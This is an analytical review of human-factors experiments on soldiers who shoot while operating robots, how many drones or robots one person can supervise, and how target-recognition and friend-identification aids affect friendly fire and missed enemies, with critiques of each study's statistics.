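| Low | 9 | 12.2 | 8.1 |

Students with high spatial ability who were steering a robot therefore found fewer targets than students with low ability who were not steering one. Choosing gunners by this test would raise scores a little but would not remove the loss. The underlying correlations were also modest, between 0.41 and 0.51 in the conditions where Joyner found one. With 20 students, a measured correlation of 0.5 could reflect a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

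The cube test, which is supposed to measure much the same ability, did not predict gunnery performance. Students who did well on it rated their workload higher than the others did (39 against 28 with the semi-autonomous robot). Joyner suggests that they felt busier because they did more at once, but they found no more gunnery targets than the others.

Attention control did not predict gunnery either. Students who reported better attention control answered more of the spoken questions correctly while steering the robot (a correlation of 0.48) and felt less workload. But when Joyner split the students into high and low groups, the difference was not significant, and Chen describes the link as positive but somewhat weak. Joyner still recommends choosing operators by both attention control and spatial orientation. The experiment gives some reason to test spatial orientation but very little to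 use the attention control questionnaire.

### Cadets with a drone picture

Burke tested a similar combination of jobs in the second experiment of the 2007 dissertation, this time with a rifle. The participants were officer cadets at the same university. As in the first experiment, the silhouettes appeared three at a time, and half of the trials included one enemy. Now they popped up in a simulated town for 1, 3, 5 or 7 seconds, and enemies were black and friends green.

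At the same time, a second projector showed a still picture, as if from a drone, within the cadet's field of view. Half of the pictures contained a possible target, such as a tank, a soldier or a military truck. The cadets pressed one of two extra triggers on the rifle to indicate whether they saw one. Each cadet did 64 trials at each exposure time on each of two days. On one day they first spent 30 minutes on a demanding navigation mission in the video game *Ghost Recon*, and on the other they watched a replay of such a mission.

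Exposure time had by far the largest effect on shooting. Burke plots the hit rates without printing the numbers, but the published statistics imply that hit rates at the best and worst exposure times differed by more than 60 percentage points. Burke thought it very improbable that anyone could do either task successfully in 1 second. The same kind of calculation implies that a target in the drone picture changed the hit rate by about half a point, which is well within the range of chance. The half hour of gaming changed it by about 5 points, which was also not significant, though the cadets reported more mental effort afterward.

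Burke concludes that the drone task did not harm the shooting. The dissertation does not state how many cadets took part, but the statistics imply ten. It gives the "observed power" of the drone comparison as 0.061, meaning that an experiment of this size would have about a 6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one measured. This mostly restates the result, since a difference of half a point would be hard to detect in almost any experiment. More usefully, Burke's figures imply that the true difference, averaged over the four exposure times, plausibly lies between about 3 points in one direction and 4 in the other. Ten cadets were therefore enough to rule out a large average effect, but not a larger effect at one particular exposure time.

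The bigger problem is that the experiment appears to have had no trials in which the cadets only shot. According to Burke's description of the procedure, they had to check a drone picture in every trial, and only the presence of a target in it varied. If so, any harm from checking the pictures would affect all the scores and would not show up as a difference between them. The experiment therefore can't settle whether a drone feed worsens shooting.

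In Burke's plots, the cadets found on average between 20% and 34% of the drone targets, with and without the game beforehand. Pressing the two triggers at random would have found half. The cadets must often have pressed "no target" without looking properly, or not answered at all. Burke suggests that the drone task didn't affect the shooting because it was too easy, but these scores fit better with the cadets having largely given up on it.

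The cadets seem to have neglected the drone more when there was an enemy among the silhouettes. Burke reports no significant effect, but the statistics imply that the cadets found about 14 points fewer drone targets with an enemy present. Technical faults had removed four cadets from this analysis, leaving only six, so the true difference could be anywhere from 38 points fewer to 9 points more. Burke's experiment therefore doesn't show whether an enemy in view draws attention from the drone.

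Burke again does not report how many friends the soldiers shot, and neither does Joyner. Neither experiment can therefore show whether soldiers shoot at more friends while also running a robot, which is the most important question for friendly fire.

### Which job loses the soldier's attention?

Burke's cadets kept shooting but overlooked most of what the drone showed them. Joyner's students missed targets on both screens, including targets around their own vehicle. A plausible explanation is that people look at whatever seems most urgent. A silhouette that pops up in front of a rifle is visible for only seconds, while a still picture off to one side seems less pressing. In Joyner's simulator, students had to steer the robot or answer its alerts, while the ground around the tank showed no obvious threat until someone searched it.

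Local security is easy to neglect because the lapse is hard to notice. An operator sees the robot stop when he stops steering it, while a gunner who stops searching doesn't see the enemy and so has no sign that anything is wrong.

Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Neither Burke nor Joyner measured where people looked or what felt urgent to them, and their experiments differ in much else. Burke's cadets made quick decisions about silhouettes, while Joyner's students searched a landscape for 15 minutes. A better test would keep both jobs the same and change only which one has a deadline. Instructions matter too. Scribner's soldiers had orders to put shooting first, while Joyner's students evidently didn't always put first the task that the experiment treated as primary.

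If the explanation is right, a soldier standing in a doorway with a scout robot's video on a small screen would make two kinds of mistakes. When a figure appears at a window, the soldier watches the window and may miss an ambush that the robot drives past. When the street is quiet, the soldier watches the screen and may take several seconds to notice the next figure at the window. The second mistake is more dangerous to the soldier and probably more common, since most of a patrol is quiet.

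The distance between the two views also matters. Joyner cites research by Wickens and colleagues in which people responded more slowly to events on displays more than about 6.4 to 7.5 degrees apart, and a 1994 study by Murray in which the time to find a target almost doubled when a second display was added. The layout of Joyner's simulator was therefore favourable, with screens about 6 degrees apart. A street and a screen at chest height are much further apart, and the soldier has to move their head and refocus to look from one to the other.

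Some of Joyner's other choices also made the combined job look easier than it would be in practice. The students were rested, the room was quiet, the robot's targets stood still, and the robot's 19-inch screen was larger than one in a tank would be. But trained gunners might have found more targets than the students did, with or without a robot. Many students also reported eye strain and other symptoms of simulator sickness afterwards, which may have lowered their scores in every condition.

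### Giving the robot to someone else

Joyner concludes that a gunner under threat should do no more than watch a robot's video. Alternatively, the crew can agree beforehand that another member takes over the robot as soon as the gunner has to fight. Joyner found no earlier research on crews that shared a robot in this way. Chen instead gave the gunner alerts that pointed to nearby targets.

The Army has since tried dividing the work among several people. In its Wingman project, a crewed vehicle fought alongside an armed unmanned one. *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) describes separate displays for the vehicle commander, the robot's gunner and the robot's operator. No one in the crew has to search for targets and drive the robot at the same time.

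Crews with armed robots then fired live ammunition at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Schaefer and other Army researchers report that the teams often reached qualifying scores on gunnery standards. But trust between crew members was low to moderate, and the soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand. Joyner's students rated steering the robot as the most demanding way to run it, so a crew that distrusts its software may take on that workload even when the robot can drive itself. The exercise did not test whether one person could do both jobs, because the crews were designed so that nobody had to.

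Soldiers on foot often have fewer people to share the work. The Army report *Soldier Cognitive Processes* examines the demands of teleoperating a small, out-of-sight ground robot while describing its pictures to leaders who can't see them. Under Wickens's model, talking should interfere less with driving than a second visual search would. But the operator still has to watch the screen, so somebody else has to guard them.

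Steering a robot demands more attention even from an operator who isn't shooting. In *Operator Workload and Heart-Rate Variability During a Simulated Reconnaissance Mission*, Chen, Drexler and colleagues gave robot operators extra listening or visual monitoring tasks. Those who teleoperated the robot had a higher workload and were less aware of their surroundings than those whose robot drove itself. Joyner also cites Schipani's 2003 field trials of the experimental vehicle simulated in the thesis. The operators' workload rose when they had to intervene and when the ground became harder to cross. A robot that drives itself on a good road may therefore need a soldier's full attention where the terrain also gives an enemy the most cover.

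## How many robots can one person supervise?

Joyner's students found about 30% fewer gunnery targets when each ran one robot than when they ran none. Armies want one soldier to run several robots, which is possible only if each robot needs little attention. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can keep working at once, and researchers estimate it from two durations. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot's performance stays acceptable when nobody attends to it. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to make its performance acceptable again, including the time to work out what is wrong.

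### Deriving fan-out

Suppose a robot needs 30 seconds of attention and then works by itself for 120 seconds. In those 120 seconds, the operator can give 30 seconds each to four other robots and get back to the first just as it needs help again. The operator can therefore run five robots. In general, the number of other robots that fit into the neglect time is NT/IT, and the first robot adds one:

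fan-out = NT/IT + 1

An operator on this schedule is always busy. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Each robot in the example takes 20% of the operator's time, so a 70% limit would allow three robots, not five. The formula also assumes the operator has no other job. Even without the 70% limit, a soldier who spends half the time watching the street could run only two.

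It assumes, too, that the robots need help one at a time and that the operator always notices. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added a waiting time (WT). A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one, as a robot would if it needed approval to fire while the operator was helping a second robot. Or it may wait because the operator hasn't realised that anything is wrong. The formula becomes:

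fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

The table applies it to the same robots.

| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting | 120 s | 30 s | 0 s | 5 |
| Each robot waits 30 seconds for attention | 120 s | 30 s | 30 s | 3 |
| Stress also doubles interaction time | 120 s | 60 s | 30 s | 2.3 |
| Bad ground also halves neglect time | 60 s | 60 s | 30 s | 1.7 |

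The numbers are invented, but the direction of the changes is realistic. Trainees in Hell Week took longer to sight a target, and operators in the Army's field trials had to work harder when the ground was hard to cross. A crew that can run five robots on a training area might manage two in a fight.

Waiting time is the weakest part of the formula. While a robot waits in a queue, the operator is working on another one, yet the formula counts the wait as extra work. Waits also get longer as robots are added, so a waiting time measured with four robots is too short for eight. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit on how many vehicles someone could control, not a forecast.

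### Robots that wait unnoticed

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits in a simulator. Twelve people, nine of them officer cadets or serving officers, each supervised four drones that flew themselves to targets in an attack on enemy air defences. The participants had to change the plan when something unexpected happened and answer questions from a simulated superior. After at least 90 minutes of training, each did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 changes of plan and one with 13.

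Three participants used each of the four versions of the planning software. One version showed the schedule as a table and another as a coloured timeline. A third also warned of busy periods and recommended changes to avoid them. In the fourth, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Problems that the participants had not noticed caused 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for drones waiting their turn. When Cummings and Mitchell put the measured waits into the formula, the predicted fan-out in the harder session fell by 36% with the software that let drones fire by themselves, and by as much as 67% with the other versions.

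The software that recommended changes did not help as intended. Participants using it became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and overlooked drones that needed attention. With three people per version, one unusual participant could have produced much of the difference between versions. But the length of the unnoticed waits matters for soldiers, because software that shortens each interaction saves no time while the operator is unaware of the problem. A soldier who is also looking for figures in windows is likely to notice a problem later than a seated participant with nothing else to do.

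The number varies across other simulations. Cummings and Mitchell cite experiments in which one person controlled between 1 and 12 aircraft, or between 1 and 8 ground vehicles. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that early tests by Olsen and Wood, who proposed the idea of fan-out, showed little gain from adding simulated search robots beyond about 8. Olsen and Wood expected that number to depend heavily on the task.

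Researchers still use the ratio to plan experiments. In *FleetScape* (2026), a study of pilots supervising fleets of inspection drones, each drone needed attention about once every 263 seconds. A manual takeover lasted 38 seconds, including 5 for the pilot to grasp the situation. If every interaction took that long, a pilot could supervise about seven drones. The researchers tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

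### One order for many robots

An operator can get past these limits by giving one order to a whole group. If an order that takes 30 seconds goes to ten robots, it takes 3 seconds of the operator's time per robot, and the operator in the example can supervise five groups of ten, or 50 robots, instead of five. This works as long as the robots in a group need attention at the same time. When one gets stuck, it needs an operator's individual attention again.

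The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental US military technology, tried the approach in a programme called OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET). It aimed for a swarm of up to 250 air and ground robots in a town. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, describe the last of its six field exercises, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, an Army base. They belonged to one of the two teams that built swarms for the programme.

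The team used small commercial drones and wheeled rovers that cost between about $750 and $3,900 each, along with simulated vehicles. The commander directed the real and simulated vehicles in the same way, though the display marked which ones were simulated. The commander stood in an upstairs room of a concrete-block building, out of sight of the robots, and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. The team had planned each mission beforehand, and the commander started its phases one by one.

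Between phases, the commander gave further orders by choosing set plays, such as surveying the outside of a building. Software picked suitable robots nearby, and the robots planned their own routes. A drone with a low battery could call for a replacement without involving the commander. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an interview about the study, Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback, who picks a play and adjusts it to the weather and the defence.

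The figure of 100 robots includes simulated vehicles. In one two-hour shift, a single commander sent out 103 different vehicles, but the team had laid out only 91 real ones, so at least 12 were simulated. In the main shifts with one commander, between 81 and 93 of the robots were real. The team laid out its largest real swarm, 140 robots, on the last day, when two commanders shared it. Simulated vehicles are easier to command because they can't block each other's paths or crash.

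### How often were the commanders overloaded?

Only two people commanded the swarm. Both had helped develop the system, had worked on the project since 2017 and used the headset for 3 to 8 hours a week. The exercise therefore shows what two expert developers could do, and a newly trained soldier may be able to do much less.

About every 10 minutes, an experimenter asked the commander to rate five kinds of workload (mental, visual, hearing, speech and physical), as well as stress and fatigue, from 1 to 7. Meanwhile, a chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured noise. Every 5 seconds, software used these readings to estimate overall workload from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counted as overload.

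About 3% of the usable workload estimates (377 of 12,181) were in overload, roughly half an hour in 17 hours of readings. Adams and colleagues write that the estimates crossed the overload threshold "frequently", and they did so in 8 of the 12 shifts with data, but the longest continuous spell lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. One commander accounted for 263 of the 377 overload estimates. The commanders still completed their missions.

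The commanders' own workload ratings averaged 33 out of 100, compared with about 47 for the estimates. Some of the worst moments weren't rated. On 17 November, for example, the experimenter should have asked for a rating at 12:40, when the estimate was in the overload range, but was distracted and missed it.

The workload estimates also have flaws, so the 3% could be too low or too high. The team couldn't fit an eye tracker inside the headset, so it filled in visual workload with an average value from a model of a person supervising one drone. Visual overload therefore would not have raised the estimate, although the job depended mainly on sight. The noise meter kept failing, and the team replaced the missing readings with random values around the average. Stress, however, could have inflated the estimate, because it raised the commanders' heart rate and breathing, which the software partly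 counted as physical work.

### What caused the peaks

Starting a prepared plan hardly raised the commander's workload, even when the plan sent out dozens of robots. Workload peaked when the commander had to deal with individual robots or system failures.

The busiest shift was on 16 November, when DARPA's guests were watching and the team wanted as many robots as possible moving. Over the first 35 minutes, 16% of the workload estimates were in overload, compared with 5% after most of the guests had left. Drones and rovers blocked one another's paths at the launch area, and the commander wrote new orders to free them instead of waiting for them to clear the blockage themselves. The highest estimate of the exercise, 70, came a few minutes into the shift, as the commander tried to find out which robots were still stuck and whether the returning ones had finished their task or been put out of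 action.

The longest period of overload came the next day, when the mobile network linking the robots kept failing and the commander tried to issue orders while the team restarted the system. Later in that shift, one type of drone began dropping to the ground in gusts of 28 miles an hour. The commander was receiving no position data at first, and team members were asking for the drones to be recalled.

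Afterwards, one commander described feeling "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose the robots. It might have launched real drones instead of simulated ones while a safety crew stood near them, so the commander had to pick vehicles one at a time. Both commanders also said that other team members talking to them added to their workload. Under these conditions, a group order stops saving time because the operator again has to attend to each robot in turn. Such conditions would be more common in war, since an enemy would jam the network.

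Counting robots per commander leaves out the people who helped the commanders by swapping batteries, watching for safety and walking through the launch area to revive robots that the scenario had put out of action. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on another OFFSET swarm, divides the work among five roles, including a commander who sets the objectives, an operator who watches the situation and recommends tactics, and an engineer responsible for the robots' condition.

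### Completed missions and correct decisions

The commanders' success is weak evidence that a person supervising a swarm would choose the right targets. In the mock town, printed black-and-white codes stood in for enemies, civilians, bombs and clues. A robot's camera read each code and software looked up its meaning, so nobody had to judge whether a blurred figure was armed. Enemies were then "neutralised" by Bluetooth once a robot came close enough.

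Adams and colleagues acknowledge that sensors would make more mistakes if they had to recognise real objects, and that this might raise the commander's workload. Live video might help a commander check a target, but the team expects that even a few feeds would add to the load. In earlier exercises, the team found video of little use outdoors because the images were poor and the robots often lost contact, and there was no live video inside buildings.

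The study measured the commanders' workload but not how accurately they told enemies from civilians, so it provides no hit rate or friendly-fire rate from which to calculate d′. A commander could complete a mission despite ordering an attack on the wrong person.

### When the number of robots changes

At Fort Campbell, the number of working robots rose and fell through each shift as batteries ran down and the scenario put robots out of action. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested whether such changes themselves affect the operator. Participants recruited online watched 7-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. Two to four seconds into each clip, one drone vanished. At the end, participants named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

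The first study had 16 participants and swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the swarm size stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. The second had 18 participants and swarms of 8 to 24 drones, and the size changed by up to 16. Judging by the designs, each participant had about 100 scored clips in the first study and 75 in the second.

After a small increase in swarm size, people tended to rate their workload the same as or lower than when the swarm had been that size all along. After a small decrease, they tended to rate it the same or higher, an effect Hunt and colleagues call "workload residue". These differences in workload faded with changes of eight drones or more, which the researchers interpret as a mental reset. Accuracy showed no clear pattern after changes of two or four drones. After changes of eight, it was lower when the swarm had grown and higher when it had shrunk.

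The effects were modest, and Hunt and colleagues present them as averages with error bars. The result for each change, such as from 8 drones to 10, is based on about 64 answers in the first study and 54 in the second. If people were right half the time, a score based on 54 answers would typically vary by about 7 percentage points by chance, enough to hide a small effect on accuracy.

Habit may also be a simpler explanation for the ratings than leftover mental load. People who have just rated one clip a 5 may give the next a 5 too, which would make a shrinking swarm seem harder and a growing one easier. Heart or eye measurements could help distinguish these explanations. Either way, the participants watched for a few seconds from home and did not command any robots. Hunt and colleagues note that software could do most such monitoring and that operators would spend more of their time giving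 tasks and handling new problems.

The number of robots affects how hard the work feels. In *From One to Many* (2024), people interacting with a swarm found the task harder and became more aroused when more of its robots were active, particularly in longer sessions. A commander who loses half a swarm may therefore find the work easier, but may not recover immediately from the strain of supervising the larger one.

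### Drones per soldier and per pilot in 2026

In ordinary practice, one person supervises far fewer than 100 robots. US civil rules still require a waiver for one person to fly more than one small drone at a time (*GURU*, 2026). The Army is slowly moving beyond one drone per person. In July 2026, it held a ten-day exercise at Fort Irwin, California, with about 10,000 participants and more than 90 new technologies (Borgeson, 2026, *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation*).

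One cavalry unit at the exercise used 11 drones. Its commander, Capt. Dominic Sparkling, told a reporter that swarm software let one operator fly three of them at once, which freed other soldiers for different tasks. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), which reports this, gives no measurements of the operator's workload or of how well the three drones were used. Other drones took a soldier's whole attention. One scout flew an attack drone through video goggles that blocked out his surroundings, and when it went beyond the range of its antenna, a second soldier had to guide him back to the target, so the fan-out was less than one.

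The desert also shortened neglect time and lengthened interaction time. Some drones overheated if they hovered too long. Others lost their connection behind ridges, so soldiers had to carry an antenna to a new position, which could expose them. The opposing force jammed the video until operators flew higher. Some drones could track a target automatically, but soldiers still had to identify it from the video and decide whether it was worth striking. One person cannot look closely at three videos at once, even with software that lets them fly three drones.

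The Air Force has not settled how many drones a fighter pilot should direct. It has ordered two types of uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters, and F-22 pilots are due to be the first to control them from the air. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that proposals have ranged from three to eight drones per pilot and that the current plan is unclear.

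At a conference on 1 December 2026, Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's procurement office, said that cognitive load was already overwhelming operators. He warned that the service could be "drowning people in the data" once it had connected everything. He wants pilots' decisions to be simple and largely intuitive, just as a phone is easy to use despite its internal complexity. These are an official's concerns, not test results, but they fit the simulator finding that an operator's attention limits the number of aircraft they can supervise.

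Fan-out gives an estimate of how long each drone would have to operate without help if one pilot supervised three or eight of them. Suppose each request takes 15 seconds of the pilot's attention, and the pilot can spare a fifth of the time from flying and fighting. Each drone would then have to manage alone between requests for about three and a half minutes in a group of three, or almost ten minutes in a group of eight. Both intervals would need to be longer to allow for requests that arrive together or that the pilot fails to notice.

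## Does a system that points out targets prevent wrong decisions?

A soldier who has to watch both a street and a robot's screen could leave some of the watching to software. Aided target recognition (AiTR) searches sensor images for possible targets and alerts the soldier to them, for example with a mark on a screen or a buzz on the side of the body that faces the target. Other aids answer a soldier's question, such as whether the figure in the rifle's sights is a friend. Both kinds can make mistakes, and a soldier who trusts a mistaken aid may shoot the wrong person or overlook an enemy.

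### False alarms, misses and the threshold

Like the soldier in signal detection theory, the software uses a threshold. It gives an alert when an object resembles a target closely enough to pass a level its designers chose. A low threshold catches nearly every enemy but causes many false alarms, while a high one causes few false alarms but misses enemies.

Suppose a detector with a d′ of 2 scans 100 objects in a town, of which 10 are enemies and 90 are residents, friends or lampposts:

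| Threshold | Enemies flagged, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (c = −0.6) | 9.5 | 31 | 23% |
| Middle (c = 0) | 8.4 | 14 | 37% |
| High (c = 0.6) | 6.6 | 5 | 57% |

With the middle threshold, the software classifies 84% of the objects correctly, but almost two thirds of its alerts are wrong because harmless objects outnumber enemies nine to one. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise 84% accuracy even though a soldier on patrol would mostly notice the false alarms.

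The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting on an alert, from reliance, which is taking no precautions when the aid gives no alert. In his account, false alarms reduce compliance because people stop believing the alerts. Misses reduce reliance because people go back to searching for themselves, which leaves less attention for anything else. The alert threshold therefore also affects which of the soldier's tasks suffers.

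Experiments with simulated drones only partly support this division. Chen cites a 2006 experiment in which false alarms and misses had largely separate effects, and a 2007 experiment in which false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. People who no longer believed the alerts apparently also stopped trusting the aid when it gave no alert. *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens, Dixon and Johnson, 2006) examined both the reliability and the threshold of an aid that looked for military targets alongside a drone operator. In a 2005 report by the same three researchers, which Chen also cites, false alarms did more harm than misses. But in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), misses hurt performance, and an alert that gave four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task. These results don't give designers a general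 rule about which error to prefer.

### Perfect alerts

The students in Joyner's study found about 30% fewer gunnery targets when they also ran a robot. Chen tested whether alerts could make up for that loss. Twenty students did the same three jobs (gunnery, running a robot and answering spoken questions) in the same kind of simulator. Each run had 10 enemies to shoot and 10 unarmed civilians to report aloud.

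In some runs, the students wore a belt with eight small vibrating units spaced evenly around the waist. When an enemy appeared, the unit facing it buzzed. As the student turned the gun's view, the buzz moved around the body until it reached the navel, which meant the enemy should be in view. In other runs, the students wore the belt and also saw a mark on a small diagram of the vehicle, and in the rest they had no alerts. The alerts never missed an enemy or gave a false alarm, but they did not point out civilians.

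With alerts, the students found significantly more enemies, detecting more than 84% of them. The alerts also helped them find more of the robot's targets when they steered it by hand and answer more of the spoken questions correctly. They rated their workload lower than the 70.5 they gave without alerts. Wickens's model predicts little interference between listening and looking, so it doesn't readily explain the gain on the spoken questions. Chen suggests that the visual and spoken tasks also draw on a common pool of resources, which the alerts partly freed.

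*Effects of tactile cueing on concurrent performance of military and robotics tasks* (2008), the journal version, also reports that alerts for the gunnery task closed the gap in robot operation between students with lower and higher spatial ability.

However, the students noticed fewer civilians with alerts. They reported 28% of the 10 in each run, compared with 45% without alerts. Chen interprets this as over-reliance, in which the students looked at the gunnery screen less because the belt would tell them when to look. That was a reasonable way to divide their attention, since it improved every other score. But a gunner who hasn't noticed civilians near a target can't take them into account when deciding whether to fire.

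The experiment doesn't show whether alerts lead to wrong shots, because Chen counted only the civilians that students reported, not any they shot at. Every alert was also correct, so a student could have fired at whatever the belt indicated without making a mistake. An aid that sometimes points at the wrong person would be a harder test.

### Two aids that were right 60% of the time

In Chen's second experiment the aids did make mistakes, though they never pointed at a civilian. Twenty-four students did the same three jobs, and Chen told them that the alerts were unreliable. Half of them had an aid that was prone to false alarms and the other half had one that was prone to misses. Out of 20 occasions per run, each aid was right on 12:

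| | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, enemy present | 10 | 2 |
| Alert, no target present | 8 | 0 |
| Silence, enemy present | 0 | 8 |
| Silence, no target present | 2 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that were right | 56% | 100% |
| Share of enemies flagged | 100% | 20% |

In signal detection terms, the two aids were equally good at detecting targets but had opposite thresholds. With zero counts replaced by half an event, the usual correction, d′ is about 0.8 for both aids, while c is −1.2 for the false-alarm-prone aid and +1.2 for the miss-prone one. Both aids were 60% reliable, so the reliability figure alone does not show this difference.

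Chen and Terrence give the students' results for each aid and each way of running the robot:

| Robot control | Aid | Enemies found | Civilians noticed | Robot's targets found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | False-alarm-prone | 78% | 33% | 91% |
| Monitoring | Miss-prone | 61% | 58% | 91% |
| Semi-autonomous | False-alarm-prone | 55% | 44% | 64% |
| Semi-autonomous | Miss-prone | 53% | 47% | 74% |
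| Teleoperated | False-alarm-prone | 64% | 32% | 77% |
| Teleoperated | Miss-prone | 50% | 41% | 64% |

The false-alarm-prone aid flagged every enemy, yet the students who used it found only 66% on average. They must often have ignored correct alerts or reacted too late, which is a sign of low compliance. Students with the miss-prone aid found 55% of the enemies. If they found both enemies it flagged in each run, they also found about 44% of the ones it missed, so they were still searching for themselves.

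That searching led the students to miss more of the robot's targets when they steered the robot themselves. Those with the miss-prone aid found 64% of these targets, significantly fewer than the 77% found by those with the false-alarm-prone aid. With the semi-autonomous robot, the students with the miss-prone aid found more, but that difference could be due to chance. They also seem to have noticed more civilians (49% against 36%, averaged over the three kinds of robot control), but with 12 students per aid this difference fell just short of significance.

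The number of enemies found did not differ significantly between the two imperfect aids either. When Chen compared these students with those from the first experiment, the miss-prone aid was significantly worse than both the perfect aid and the false-alarm-prone one. This comparison is weaker than one within a single experiment because the two groups were tested at different times.

The students' workload ratings depended mainly on what they did with the robot. They rated their workload 61 out of 100 when they only monitored the robot's video, 70 when they managed the semi-autonomous robot and 78 when they teleoperated it. Joyner's students rated the three tasks in the same order but much lower (29, 36 and 43), so the order is more likely than the scores to hold for other crews. Switching between the two aids did not significantly change the overall rating.

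False alarms in this experiment pointed at empty ground, so they distracted students briefly and reduced their trust in the aid but never put a civilian in danger. A real detector's false alarms are different because it confuses things that look alike, such as a man with a rifle and a man with a shovel. Chen's experiments measure whether alerts help busy people find enemies, but not how often a busy person would shoot a civilian whom the aid had marked as an enemy.

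### Who follows the alerts

Chen used a questionnaire to divide the students into halves with higher and lower attention control. Students with high attention control tended to disregard the false-alarm-prone aid, and they kept searching when the miss-prone aid gave no alert. Those with low attention control followed the alerts closely. With the false-alarm-prone aid, they found about as many enemies as the students with the perfect aid, but they did very poorly with the miss-prone aid because they also relied on it when it gave no alert.

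Students with low attention control appeared to rely more on the miss-prone aid as their workload grew. They missed more enemies as the robot task got harder, and for this group the difference between monitoring and teleoperating was statistically significant. This should concern commanders, because the people who find it hardest to do several things at once may rely most on the software, especially when they are busiest.

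The evidence on how attention control affects people's use of these aids is thin. Splitting 24 students by aid and by attention control leaves about six in each group. Chen and Terrence's report and Chen's later account of the same data also differ on one result. In the report, students with high attention control found more enemies with the aid that tended to miss targets, but in the later account they did about equally well with both aids.

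According to both accounts, the two halves did not differ in how much they said they trusted the aid, even though they used it differently. Asking soldiers whether they trust a system is therefore a poor way to find out who will act on its mistakes, and watching what they do when it is wrong would reveal more.

### A rifle that asks whether the target is a friend

Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, tested an aid with live ammunition and counted friendly-fire errors. The aid imitated a device the Army was then developing, in which a laser on the rifle sends a coded signal to the target and a friendly soldier's transponder answers it. The shooter learns that the target is a friend if an answer comes back, and otherwise hears "unknown". The device cannot confirm an enemy, because a resident, an ally without the equipment or a comrade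 with a flat battery would also give no answer.

Twelve military police soldiers fired from a fixed position at Aberdeen Proving Ground. In each run, 10 enemy and 5 friendly silhouettes popped up for 3 to 4 seconds, 75 to 200 metres away. The friendly ones wore standard Army camouflage and the enemies wore a tiger-stripe pattern. The soldiers had orders to shoot every enemy on sight and minimize friendly fire. To query a target, they pressed a switch on the rifle and heard the answer in a headset.

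Each soldier shot with no aid, with an aid that recognised all five friends, and with an aid that recognised only three and labelled the other two "unknown". Kogler told the soldiers before each run which condition they were in. In all three conditions, they wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light, with 2% being similar to dusk.

Kogler's tables give every soldier's errors, and adding them up shows how many of the 60 friendly targets in each condition the soldiers fired at:

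| Light through the goggles | No aid | Aid recognises 3 of 5 friends | Aid recognises all friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| 10% | 22 | 12 | 0 |
| 2% | 41 | 17 | 0 |
| All 180 targets | 83 (46%) | 38 (21%) | 0 |

The aid that recognised every friend eliminated friendly fire, and the one that recognised 60% of them cut it by more than half. Soldiers did not miss more enemies with either aid. They failed to fire at 13% of enemies without an aid, 12% with the imperfect aid and 9% with the perfect one, and chance could easily produce these differences. In data pooled over all the soldiers, the imperfect aid raised d′ from about 1.2 to 2.0.

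Kogler warns that soldiers may misuse an imperfect aid by relying on it in poor light and shooting the friends it fails to recognise. The soldiers did rely on it more in the dark. With the imperfect aid, they estimated that their own eyes accounted for 60% of their decisions in the clearest goggles and 23% in the darkest. But there is little sign in the error counts that this made their decisions worse. No soldier fired at more than two friends in any run with the imperfect aid, and the aid failed to recognise two friends per run. If all 38 errors were shots at those friends, the soldiers fired at 53% of the 72 that the aid failed to recognise. Without any aid, they fired at 46% of friends.

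At the darkest setting, the error rate was 71% for friends the aid did not recognise, compared with 68% for all friends without the aid. The imperfect aid protected the friends it recognised and left the others at about the same risk as without it. It may have slightly increased the risk to unrecognised friends, but 72 targets are too few to show this.

Querying the target took soldiers 1.9 seconds on average, but they fired at enemies about as quickly with an aid (3.3 seconds) as without one (3.4 seconds). Kogler concludes that the answer saved as much time in deciding as the query took. These times may not capture the full delay, however, because the targets dropped after 3 to 4 seconds and soldiers who were too slow to fire had no recorded time.

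The soldiers in Kogler's experiment had no radio to answer and no robot to watch. Pressing a switch and waiting for a voice is a small extra job, and the experiment can't show whether soldiers with several other jobs would still do it every time.

### Telling soldiers how good the aid is

Kogler's soldiers knew how reliable their aid was, which may have helped them use it sensibly. Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands tested this in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009). Twenty-four people did a simulated identification task with and without the same kind of aid, which could answer only "friend" or "unknown". The aid's reliability varied between sessions, and the researchers told half of the participants how reliable it was.

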